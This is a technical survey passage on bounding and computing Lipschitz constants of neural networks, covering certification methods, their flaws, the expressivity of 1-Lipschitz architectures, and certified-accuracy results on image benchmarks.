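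Half of the bound disappears in two equal steps. The first layer's output points along (1, −1), and ReLU deletes one of its coordinates, which divides its length by √2. What remains lies at 45 degrees to (1, 1), the direction that the second layer stretches most, and this costs another factor of √2. (No other ReLU network for |x| has a layerwise bound below 2 either, as Huster and colleagues proved in 2019.)

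Changing one sign gives a different failure:

x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The second matrix is now (1, −1), which is exactly aligned with the first layer's output. The product of the layer norms is still 2, but the network returns its input unchanged, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The slope could be 2 only if both units were active at once, which is impossible because x and −x are never both positive.

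### Why the true constant is hard to compute

A network that sums one hidden layer of ReLU units computes f(x) = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x). Its gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors wᵢ of the active units. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of units is active at some x, so the global Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector formed by summing a subset of the wᵢ. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ subsets.

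Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, by showing that such networks can encode the problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out exact answers on small networks or upper bounds tighter than the product of layer norms.

### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux's own method, SeqLip, still multiplies factors, one for each activation layer, but each factor accounts for how the matrices on either side of that layer align. To compute a factor, SeqLip uses the singular vectors of the two matrices and searches for the activation slopes, each between 0 and 1, that allow the most stretch. Each inner matrix appears in two neighbouring factors and contributes the square roots of its singular values to each, so that they are not counted twice.

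If the two units have slopes s₁ and s₂, the network for |x| has overall slope s₁ − s₂. Its absolute value is at most 1, so SeqLip gives the exact answer. The second network has overall slope s₁ + s₂, and SeqLip gives 2 because its search includes the case where both units are active.

The possible gain grows with depth. If two directions are random and the dimension is high, even the slopes that preserve the most stretch keep only about 1/π of it. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so the product could be too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. This assumes that each matrix stretches one direction far more than all the others, which is the most favourable case for SeqLip.

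Scaman and Virmaux tested the method on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. Two inputs are few enough for a grid search over the input space to get close to the true constant:

| Linear layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers SeqLip is almost eight times tighter than the product, but it is still 144 times the value from the grid search.

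For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product is 36 million and SeqLip gives 5.5 million. With the product, a margin of 10 certifies a Euclidean radius of about 0.0000002. An exhaustive search over slopes is practical only up to about 20 units per layer, so Scaman and Virmaux used gradient ascent for AlexNet. They also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Both shortcuts can miss the maximum, so the SeqLip figure is only an estimate.

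### Semidefinite programs

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, treat all the layers together. Their method, LipSDP, compares two inputs. If the value entering a ReLU unit changes by d, the unit's output changes by some amount a between 0 and d, so a(d − a) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each unit's inequality a non-negative weight and adds them up. It then looks for the weights that prove the smallest ρ for which

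‖change in output‖² ≤ ρ · ‖change in input‖²

and √ρ is the Lipschitz bound. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that standard solvers can take to its global optimum.

For |x|, one can do the calculation by hand with both weights equal to one. If x changes by d, the values entering the two units change by d and −d, and their outputs change by a and b. Adding a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0 gives a² + b² ≤ (a − b)d. Therefore

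(a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2(a − b)d ≤ (a − b)² + d²

and so (a + b)² ≤ d². Since a + b is the change in the network's output, the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. On the second network, LipSDP gives 2, like SeqLip. Its inequalities treat each unit separately and so allow a = d and b = −d together.

The most detailed version of LipSDP also couples pairs of units, and these extra inequalities are not always true. They require

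(a₁ − a₂)(d₁ − d₂) ≥ (a₁ − a₂)²

Suppose the value entering one unit rises from 0 to 1 and the value entering another rises from −2 to −1. Then d₁ = d₂ = 1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1, which is false. The coupled version can therefore return a number below the true constant. Fazlyab and colleagues found that its results nearly matched a lower bound on the constant, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when the method can return values that are too low.

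LipSDP is also limited by size. The number of unknowns ranges from one per layer in its coarsest version to roughly the square of the number of units in its most detailed one. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) reports that LipSDP failed with an error on medium-sized MNIST networks.

### Exact values for small networks

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computes exact constants by branch and bound, extending an earlier algorithm for ReLU networks to any piecewise linear activation, including GroupSort. The algorithm works as follows:

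1. Treat the whole input space as one region, and list the units that may switch state within it.
2. Bound the gradient over the region, using the range of slopes that those units can have.
3. Take the region with the highest bound and split it where one of its listed units switches.
4. If no unit can switch within a region, the network is linear there, and a single matrix norm gives the exact constant for that region.
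5. Discard any region whose bound is below the largest exact value found so far, and repeat from step 3.

Both two-unit networks above need only one split, at x = 0, and the answer is 1 for both. In general, though, the number of regions can grow exponentially. If the user stops the algorithm early, it still returns valid upper and lower bounds.

Splittgerber trained small networks without any Lipschitz constraint, some on samples of the absolute value function and others on tables of real data. The figures for the absolute value are means over 20 runs:

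| Training data | Activation | Product of norms | Exact constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | ReLU | 3.12 | 1.15 | 2.7 |
| Absolute value | GroupSort | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| Abalone | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.21 | 1.3 |
| Abalone | GroupSort | 10.41 | 4.49 | 2.3 |
| Wine quality | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.74 | 3.4 |
| Wine quality | GroupSort | 3.78 | 2.79 | 1.4 |
| Bike sharing | ReLU | 30,848 | 10,802 | 2.9 |

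GroupSort deletes no values, so it removes one of the two sources of error in the |x| example, but the directions can still be misaligned. On the abalone data, the product was a worse estimate for the GroupSort network than for the ReLU network, so changing the activation does not reliably tighten the bound.

The comparison also showed the problem with coupled LipSDP. On the wine network, the coupled version returned 1.30, below the exact Lipschitz constant of 1.74, while the uncoupled version returned a valid bound of 1.84. On the bike-sharing network, the coupled version returned 5,895, little more than half the true value. Splittgerber calls the wine result implausible. The false inequality would explain both underestimates.

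Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is impractical for networks much larger than the bike-sharing network, which has hidden layers of only 20, 16 and 8 units. Its constant took almost eleven hours to compute, and the run for its GroupSort counterpart had not finished after 24 hours.

### The gap in large networks

For networks of practical size, researchers can only bound the Lipschitz constant from above and below. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared an upper bound, the product of layer norms, with a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at any training example. For ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude on 200,000 ImageNet images. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. An average excess factor of 6.3 per layer compounds to about 10⁴⁰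 over 50 layers.

This gap between an upper and a lower bound may overstate the product's error, because the network may be steeper away from the images. Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is nevertheless close to the Lipschitz constant on inputs that resemble the data, and their tests between training examples support this. They checked it more directly on a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, where the product was 389 and the largest gradient at a training point was 136. Evaluating the gradient at one million points spread over the whole input square raised the largest value only to 144.

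*Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks with random weights, as they are at the start of training. For a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, it proves that the Lipschitz constant is very likely to lie between √d/(4√2) and a fixed multiple of √d, whatever the number N of hidden units. With the same scaling of the weights, standard estimates for random matrices put the product of the layer norms near √2·(√N + √d), which grows with N. In a very wide network, quadrupling N roughly doubles the product, while the range for the true constant stays the same.

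With L hidden layers, their lower bound is √d/4, and their upper bound contains the factor (3√2)^L, which is 1.9 million for ten layers. This upper bound is not the product of layer norms. The true constant may lie anywhere between the two bounds, so part of the gap may come from the proof rather than the networks.

### Training against the bound

These networks were not trained to keep the product of norms small. This is a serious objection to using the gaps as evidence against global constraints, because a network can adapt to the bound during training.

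Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use the product bound directly in training. They add an extra class whose score is the highest that any rival could reach, relative to the predicted class, within a chosen radius if the bound were exact. When this score is the largest, the network outputs the extra class, which means it could not certify its prediction. The extra class is never the right label, so the ordinary classification loss rises whenever the margin is too small to certify with the bound.

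After training, they used optimisation to find a lower bound on each network's true constant:

| Data | Product of norms | Lower bound on true constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |

The product was therefore at most about twice the true constant on all three datasets. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, the product was above ten million. The difference probably arises because training now penalizes unused stretch. If a layer greatly stretches a direction that later layers ignore, the bound rises without any margin rising, so training can lower the loss by reducing that stretch.

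Networks with orthogonal layers and GroupSort can avoid this overstatement by construction, because an orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally and GroupSort only reorders values. If each weight matrix has orthonormal rows, which requires that no layer be wider than the one before it, the Jacobian also has orthonormal rows, so its norm is exactly one, the same as the product. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the product as close to the true constant for networks that are Lipschitz by design, but says it can be very loose for a standard ResNet-110.

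In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) used Leino and colleagues' method to train an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. A global bound certified 95.74% of its test predictions at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, while several attacks at the same radius left 97.46% unchanged. Looseness in the bound can therefore account for at most 1.72 percentage points of the uncertified predictions. After ordinary training, the product of layer norms would be useless for a network this deep.

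Part of this tightness comes from how the last layer is handled. The general certificate multiplies the last layer's norm by √2 to cover every pair of classes. For each pair, both groups instead use the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows, which is never larger and can be much smaller if the rows are similar.

Training makes the bound tight by producing a different network. This doesn't help someone who wants to certify an existing network, whose product of layer norms remains very large.

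### When the computed bound is too low

Power iteration can err only by underestimating a layer's norm, and an underestimate can invalidate a certificate. The method computes ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for some vector v, which by definition cannot exceed ‖W‖. In the earlier example, three rounds gave 1.19 for a matrix of norm 1.2. If each layer of a twenty-layer network had the same relative error, the certified radius would be 18% too large.

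Leino and colleagues accept such errors during training and run power iteration to convergence before certifying. Tobler and colleagues object that the estimate still converges from below. Power iteration can also miss the largest singular value if the starting vector is perpendicular to the corresponding singular vector.

They instead use Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on ‖W‖. For singular values of 1.2 and 0.8, the bounds for n = 0 to 3 are 1.442, 1.255, 1.206 and 1.2001. The bound quickly approaches ‖W‖ because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the Frobenius norm.

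Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. The program calculates with exact fractions, and when it cuts numbers to 16 decimal places, it adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof takes a few textbook facts about norms as axioms, and Dafny checks the rest, including the routine that rounds square roots upwards.

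While building it, they found that Leino and colleagues' software could issue false certificates. The most damaging case came from a bug in power iteration, not from stopping the iteration too early. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing the vector by it. If the weights are so small that the length is far below 10⁻⁹, each round shrinks the vector, and the estimated norm comes out much too low.

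Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This left the network's function and the true product of norms essentially unchanged but drove the computed norm of the second-to-last layer towards zero. The software then reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Leino and colleagues' best genuine result at that radius was 62.8%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the software had certified as safe. Someone could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness, and anyone who checked the claim with this software would confirm it.

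A second bug certified, at every radius, any input whose output scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary. In a third failure, floating-point arithmetic rounded the bound to zero for extremely small weights.

For networks trained in good faith, the verified certifier's share of correct and certified predictions was only 0.01 percentage points lower than the original software's on MNIST, 0.03 lower on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and 0.22 lower on CIFAR-10. Computing the bounds took about 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

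The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes the network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds at every step, and this rounding could still invalidate a certificate when the margin barely meets the requirement.

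## What a network with bounded layers can represent

A limit on the layerwise bound excludes many networks, possibly including good classifiers. Whether this reduces robustness depends on whether an accurate classifier with low sensitivity exists and whether a network with a small layerwise bound can compute it.

### A smooth classifier for separated data

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that such a classifier exists by writing one down. Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and suppose that examples with different labels always lie more than c apart. Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the positive and negative examples nearest to x, and define

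- f(x) = 1 − (2/c)·‖x − x⁺‖ if x⁺ is within c/2 of x
- f(x) = −1 + (2/c)·‖x − x⁻‖ if x⁻ is within c/2 of x
- f(x) = 0 otherwise

The graph of f has a cone of height 1 over every positive example and an inverted cone under every negative one. Cones of opposite sign cannot overlap, because their centres are more than c apart. The slope never exceeds 2/c, so f is 2/c-Lipschitz, and its sign is correct at every point less than c/2 from an example.

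Real image datasets have large gaps of this kind. Huster and colleagues found that for 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance. For CIFAR-10 the figure is 4.58. If the construction leaves out the remaining 5%, f certifies all the others at a radius of 2.03 on MNIST and 2.29 on CIFAR-10. Tsuzuku and colleagues reached a median certified radius of 1.02 on MNIST test images.

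The function is useless for new images, since it returns zero for anything further than c/2 from every training example. Huster and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that networks trained with a penalty on the layerwise bound underfit instead. On MNIST, the certificates of such networks fell well short of c/2 even on the training images. Certificates on new images were about as good, and extra units or longer training barely helped. They concluded that the layerwise bound was limiting which functions the networks could learn.

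### Any boundary, but not any margin

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a Lipschitz constraint does not make classifiers less expressive, contrary to common belief. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its predictions.

They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce essentially any decision boundary between two classes. One such function is the signed distance from x to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is one almost everywhere, and its certificate equals the true distance to the boundary, which no certificate can exceed. In their experiments, a 1-Lipschitz network learned the signed distance to a nearly fractal snowflake curve, and another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

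For a ReLU network, the rescaling also works layer by layer. Dividing a ReLU unit's input by a positive number divides its output by the same number, so dividing every weight matrix by its norm and adjusting the biases to match gives each layer a bound of one without changing the network's predictions. A ReLU network with bounded layers can therefore represent every decision boundary that an ordinary one can, though its scores may be smaller.

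The score |x| − 1 changes sign at x = 1 and x = −1. The two-unit ReLU network for |x| has a layerwise bound of 2, so under a limit of 1 the score must be scaled down to (|x| − 1)/2. At x = 3, the boundary is 2 away, but the score and the certified radius are both only 1. The question is therefore how closely a layer-bounded network's scores can match the signed distance to the boundary.

Small scores also affect training. Béthune and colleagues write the usual loss for two classes as log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and τ is a scale factor called the temperature, which most software sets to 1. Suppose two examples with opposite labels lie 2 apart. The best scores a 1-Lipschitz function can give them are +1 and −1, so their lowest possible average loss is 0.31 at τ = 1 and 0.00005 at τ = 10. With a low temperature, training can reduce the loss more by widening margins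 that are already positive than by correcting mistakes, and it may ignore a small group of examples. Béthune and colleagues blame the default temperature for part of the low accuracy others had reported for 1-Lipschitz networks.

### The limit in the ∞-norm

Huster and colleagues also proved a limit on what layer-bounded ReLU networks can compute. The limit applies when perturbations are measured in ℓ∞ and layers in the matching matrix ∞-norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

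Along a straight line through the input space, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of one variable. Let V be the sum of the sizes of all the changes in its slope, including the change from zero to the initial slope and the change from the final slope back to zero. A linear function with slope s has V = 2|s|. For the absolute value function, the slope goes from 0 to −1, then to 1, then back to 0, so V = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

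If the product of the layers' ∞-norms is at most k, then V is at most 2k. The proof follows V through the network:

1. Along a line on which no input coordinate changes faster than t, each coordinate has V of at most 2.
2. The V of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the individual V's, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A linear layer therefore multiplies the largest V by at most its ∞-norm.
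3. ReLU does not increase V. It sets the slope to zero wherever the function is negative. If the function enters a negative stretch with slope −a and leaves it with slope b, its slope already changed by at least a + b in between. After ReLU the slope goes from −a to 0 and then to b, a total change of exactly a + b.

Since |x| has V = 4, a network that represents it must have a layerwise bound of at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and n kinks has V = 2n + 2, so it requires a bound of at least n + 1. With nine kinks, the true Lipschitz constant is 1 but the layerwise bound is at least 10, so the certified radii are at most a tenth of what the true constant would allow. A sine wave over the whole real line is also 1-Lipschitz, but no finite layerwise bound is large enough to represent it.

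Huster and colleagues extended this limit to the spectral norm on the grounds that ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞. The inequality is false. The column (1, 1)ᵀ has an ∞-norm of 1, because each row contains a single 1, but its spectral norm is √2. Even if the inequality were true, it would imply only that networks with small ∞-norms also have small spectral norms, but the extension requires the converse.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent |x| only if the product of its two layers' spectral norms is at least 2. Let wᵢ be the weights into the hidden units and vᵢ the weights out of them. The slope of |x| jumps by 2 at x = 0. This jump equals the sum of vᵢ|wᵢ| over the units that switch there, which is at most ‖v‖·‖w‖, the product of the layer norms. Deeper ReLU networks can represent |x| with a product below 2.

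### How ReLU loses slope

Anil and colleagues found a different obstacle that does apply to the spectral norm. They considered networks with a single output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most one, and an activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most one. If the gradient of such a network has length one almost everywhere, the network must be linear.

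The proof works backwards from the output. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so none may shorten it. The last layer is a row of weights of length one, and the activation multiplies each weight by a slope between 0 and 1. The row keeps its length only if the slope is 1 for every unit with a non-zero weight. Those units always act linearly, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer, back to the input.

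A ReLU network with these constraints can therefore be nonlinear only by giving up some of the slope the constraints allow. Anil and colleagues saw this in networks trained on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The largest Jacobian norm on the training data was closer to 8 for the ReLU network, while a GroupSort network came much nearer to the limit. Without a constraint, almost no ReLU unit was active on more than 40% of the training images. Under the tightest constraint, about 10% of the units were active on every image and so added no nonlinearity.

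GroupSort, which only reorders values, avoids this loss. The version with groups of two, MaxMin, replaces a pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). It computes the absolute value as follows:

x → (x/√2, −x/√2) → (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2) → |x|

The first and last steps are linear maps of norm one, so the layerwise bound is 1, the true constant.

Anil and colleagues also compared activations on their cone-fitting task, where a perfect score is 1:

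| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra depth helped ReLU only slightly. MaxMin and sorting the whole layer can in principle compute the same functions, so the gap between them comes from network size and training.

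MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Under this variant, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions. It must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and it must be able to take any two values at any two points, provided the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. MaxMin meets the first condition by computing the maximum and minimum, and a linear function meets the second.

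This proof bounds every layer after the first in the ∞-norm. Taking the maximum of two networks requires running them side by side, with their first weight matrices stacked. Stacking leaves the largest row norm unchanged but can raise the spectral norm from 1 to √2. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether the result also holds with spectral norms, the constraint they mostly used in practice.

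Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, showed that 3m² + m − 1 units are enough to represent exactly a function of one variable with m linear pieces. The zigzag with nine kinks has ten pieces, so a MaxMin network can represent it with at most 309 units and a layerwise bound of 1, whereas a ReLU network needs a bound of 10 in the same norm.

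For a general 1-Lipschitz function on the unit cube in d dimensions, the theorem's upper bound on the network size needed for an error of ε is of order (2√d/ε)^(d²). With two inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 640,000 units. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the exponent alone is 614,656. Smaller networks may well be enough, but the theorem does not show that any network of practical size is.

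### Residual connections

ReLU can do the work of MaxMin if the network has residual connections. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τ·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and τ between 0 and 2

which include the convex potential layer. Set τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), and apply the layer to a pair (x₁, x₂). If x₂ is larger, the layer swaps the two numbers, and otherwise it leaves them alone. This is exactly MaxMin. The ReLU only switches a reflection on or off, and a reflection preserves length.

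These layers can compute maxima and minima, so Anil and colleagues' approach also applies to them. Murari and colleagues prove that the residual networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set.

The first theorem sets no separate limit on the norm of the linear map at the start of the network. It requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, but one cannot check this by multiplying the layer norms. The theorem does not cover earlier networks of this type, which limit the norm of that map to one.

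A second theorem gives explicit limits for every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. Its networks add linear maps between the residual layers. These maps can stretch Euclidean distances, but the limits together still guarantee that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

Neither theorem covers a vector of class scores. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove the approximation result only for a family that also contains networks with Lipschitz constants above one. One could train a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class, but the gap between two scores could then change at a rate of up to 2, compared with √2 for a single 1-Lipschitz network that outputs all the scores, so the same margin would certify a smaller radius.

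### Plain ReLU networks are enough

*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) proves that ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs, even when every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most one. The result holds for any number of inputs and outputs, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm, and requires neither residual connections nor a different activation. Goujon developed the construction with help from a large language model, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

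The absolute value function illustrates the main idea. Each number x is placed in the plane at (x, 0). The goal is to fold both halves of the horizontal axis up onto the vertical axis, so that each point's height becomes |x|. The only operation allowed is projection onto a half-plane, which moves every point outside the half-plane to the nearest point on its edge and leaves all other points in place.

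To turn the right half of the axis upwards by an angle θ, project it onto a line at that angle. This multiplies its length by cos θ and does not move the left half. Then do the same on the left. After J such turns of 90°/J, both halves point straight up and the height is cos(90°/J)^J · |x|:

| Turns | Height | Layerwise bound for \|x\| itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.50·\|x\| | 2.00 |
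| 3 | 0.65·\|x\| | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.88·\|x\| | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.988·\|x\| | 1.01 |

Two turns are no better than the two-unit network, but smaller turns lose less in total.

Each projection is a ReLU layer between two linear maps of norm one. It rotates the plane so that the edge of the half-plane is perpendicular to one axis, clips the coordinate on that axis, and rotates back. ReLU can clip a number t at β, because min(t, β) = β − ReLU(β − t). It can also pass a number through unchanged, because t = ReLU(t + B) − B whenever t is at least −B. The theorem needs a bounded set of inputs so that one large B works for all of them. The shifts by β and B are biases, so they do not affect the norms of the linear maps.

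The general proof has the same structure:

1. Choose a finite set of sample inputs xᵢ so dense that every input is close to one of them. The network only has to send each xᵢ close to f(xᵢ). Both f and the network are 1-Lipschitz, so neither can change much between samples.
2. Place each sample at (xᵢ, 0) in a space of d + m dimensions, and move it in J small turns to a point near (0, f(xᵢ)).
3. Make each turn with a proximal map. For a convex function φ, this map sends a point v to the point u that minimises φ(u) + ½‖u − v‖². Goujon uses a piecewise linear φ with one piece per sample.
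4. Approximate each proximal map by a projection onto the region above the graph of a scaled-down φ. That region is an intersection of half-spaces. Projecting onto the half-spaces in turn, and averaging with the starting point after each round, comes as close as desired to the projection onto the whole region.

Small turns are necessary because proximal maps satisfy ‖Δ′‖² ≤ ⟨Δ′, Δ⟩, where Δ and Δ′ are the differences between two points before and after the map. A single quarter turn would make Δ′ perpendicular to Δ, so the right-hand side would be zero and the map would have to send both points to the same place. A turn by θ satisfies the inequality if it also multiplies distances by cos θ. Over J turns, distances shrink by at most a fraction π²/(8J) in total, or about 1.2% for a hundred turns. Every block is 1-Lipschitz, so later blocks cannot enlarge errors from earlier ones.

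Goujon's theorem refutes Huster and colleagues' extension to the spectral norm, since a zigzag with any number of kinks is 1-Lipschitz. Their result for the ∞-norm still holds. Goujon's networks depend on rotations, and a 45° rotation has an ∞-norm of √2. The theorem is also consistent with Anil and colleagues' result, because the slope of the folded function approaches one but never reaches it.

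It also answers the question that Anil and colleagues left open. MaxMin turns the pair (x, 0) into (ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x)). Appending the zero and keeping only the first output are both linear maps of norm one, so a MaxMin network can reproduce any of Goujon's ReLU networks within the spectral-norm limit.

Goujon puts no limit on network depth or width. Even for |x|, a hundred turns take two hundred projections. A general function needs many rounds of projections for each turn, with one half-space per sample, and the number of samples can grow exponentially with the input dimension. The theorem also does not show that gradient descent can find such networks. ReLU's low scores on the cone task therefore still matter in practice, but they reflect the networks' size and training, not a limit on what bounded ReLU networks can compute.

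### The law of robustness

Another limit depends on the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that any model that fits noisy training data closely must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has very many parameters. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, states their law as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

Lipschitz constant ≥ ε·√(nd/p)

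Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. The number ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level, which is the mean squared error of predicting the average label for each input. A model can get below that level only by memorising noise.

The law rests on these assumptions:

- The labels are partly random, even given the input.
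- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of one satisfy this, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere.
- The parameters lie in a bounded set, and the output changes at a limited rate as they change. Both limits enter the result only through a logarithm.

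The formula comes from a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on the data, so it can match the noise in n labels only with probability roughly e^(−nε²d/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nε²d/L², and solving for L gives the law. The argument does not depend on the architecture, so it applies whether or not the layers have norm limits.

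CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with 1.5 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 10. It falls to 1 only at 154 million parameters, about 3,000 per image. These figures show how the required Lipschitz constant scales, but not how large it must be. With the explicit constants in Peter's version, the proven lower bound for the 1.5-million-parameter network is below 0.01 even in the most favourable case. Photographs may also fail to satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions.

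Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network fitted random labels almost perfectly. This is consistent with the law, which concerns squared error rather than accuracy. Accuracy requires only that the right class has the highest score, whereas a low squared error requires the scores to be close to the labels in size. Dividing a network by its Lipschitz constant preserves its accuracy but shrinks its scores, which can raise the squared error back above the noise level. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

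The requirement of about nd parameters also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Peter considers inputs with heavier, exponential tails, for which the original bound still holds as long as the number of parameters p, multiplied by its logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For much larger models, the guarantee weakens, and the number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant of order one falls from about nd to about n√d. For CIFAR-10, that would be 2.8 million instead of 154 million.

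Even nd parameters may not be enough, because the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Peter cites a 2023 analysis in which Bombari and colleagues studied random-feature models, where training adjusts only the last layer. In their setting, these models stayed sensitive to small input changes no matter how many parameters they had.

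## What global constraints cost in accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the best 1-Lipschitz network now classifies unaltered images about as accurately as an ordinary ResNet, but it needs hundreds of millions of parameters and many generated training images. On harder datasets, it is still at least fifteen percentage points less accurate. The norm limits alone do not cause this gap, since rescaling a plain ReLU network so that every layer has norm one changes its scores but not its predictions. The gap could instead come from the margins needed for certification, too little data, or the difficulty of training.

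### Current results

Two recent architectures have the best published figures. LipNeXt is the convolution-free design by Hu and colleagues. BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced, is a convolutional network made of block-reflection layers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Certified accuracy here is for a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Both are in per cent:

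| Data | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 |
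| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

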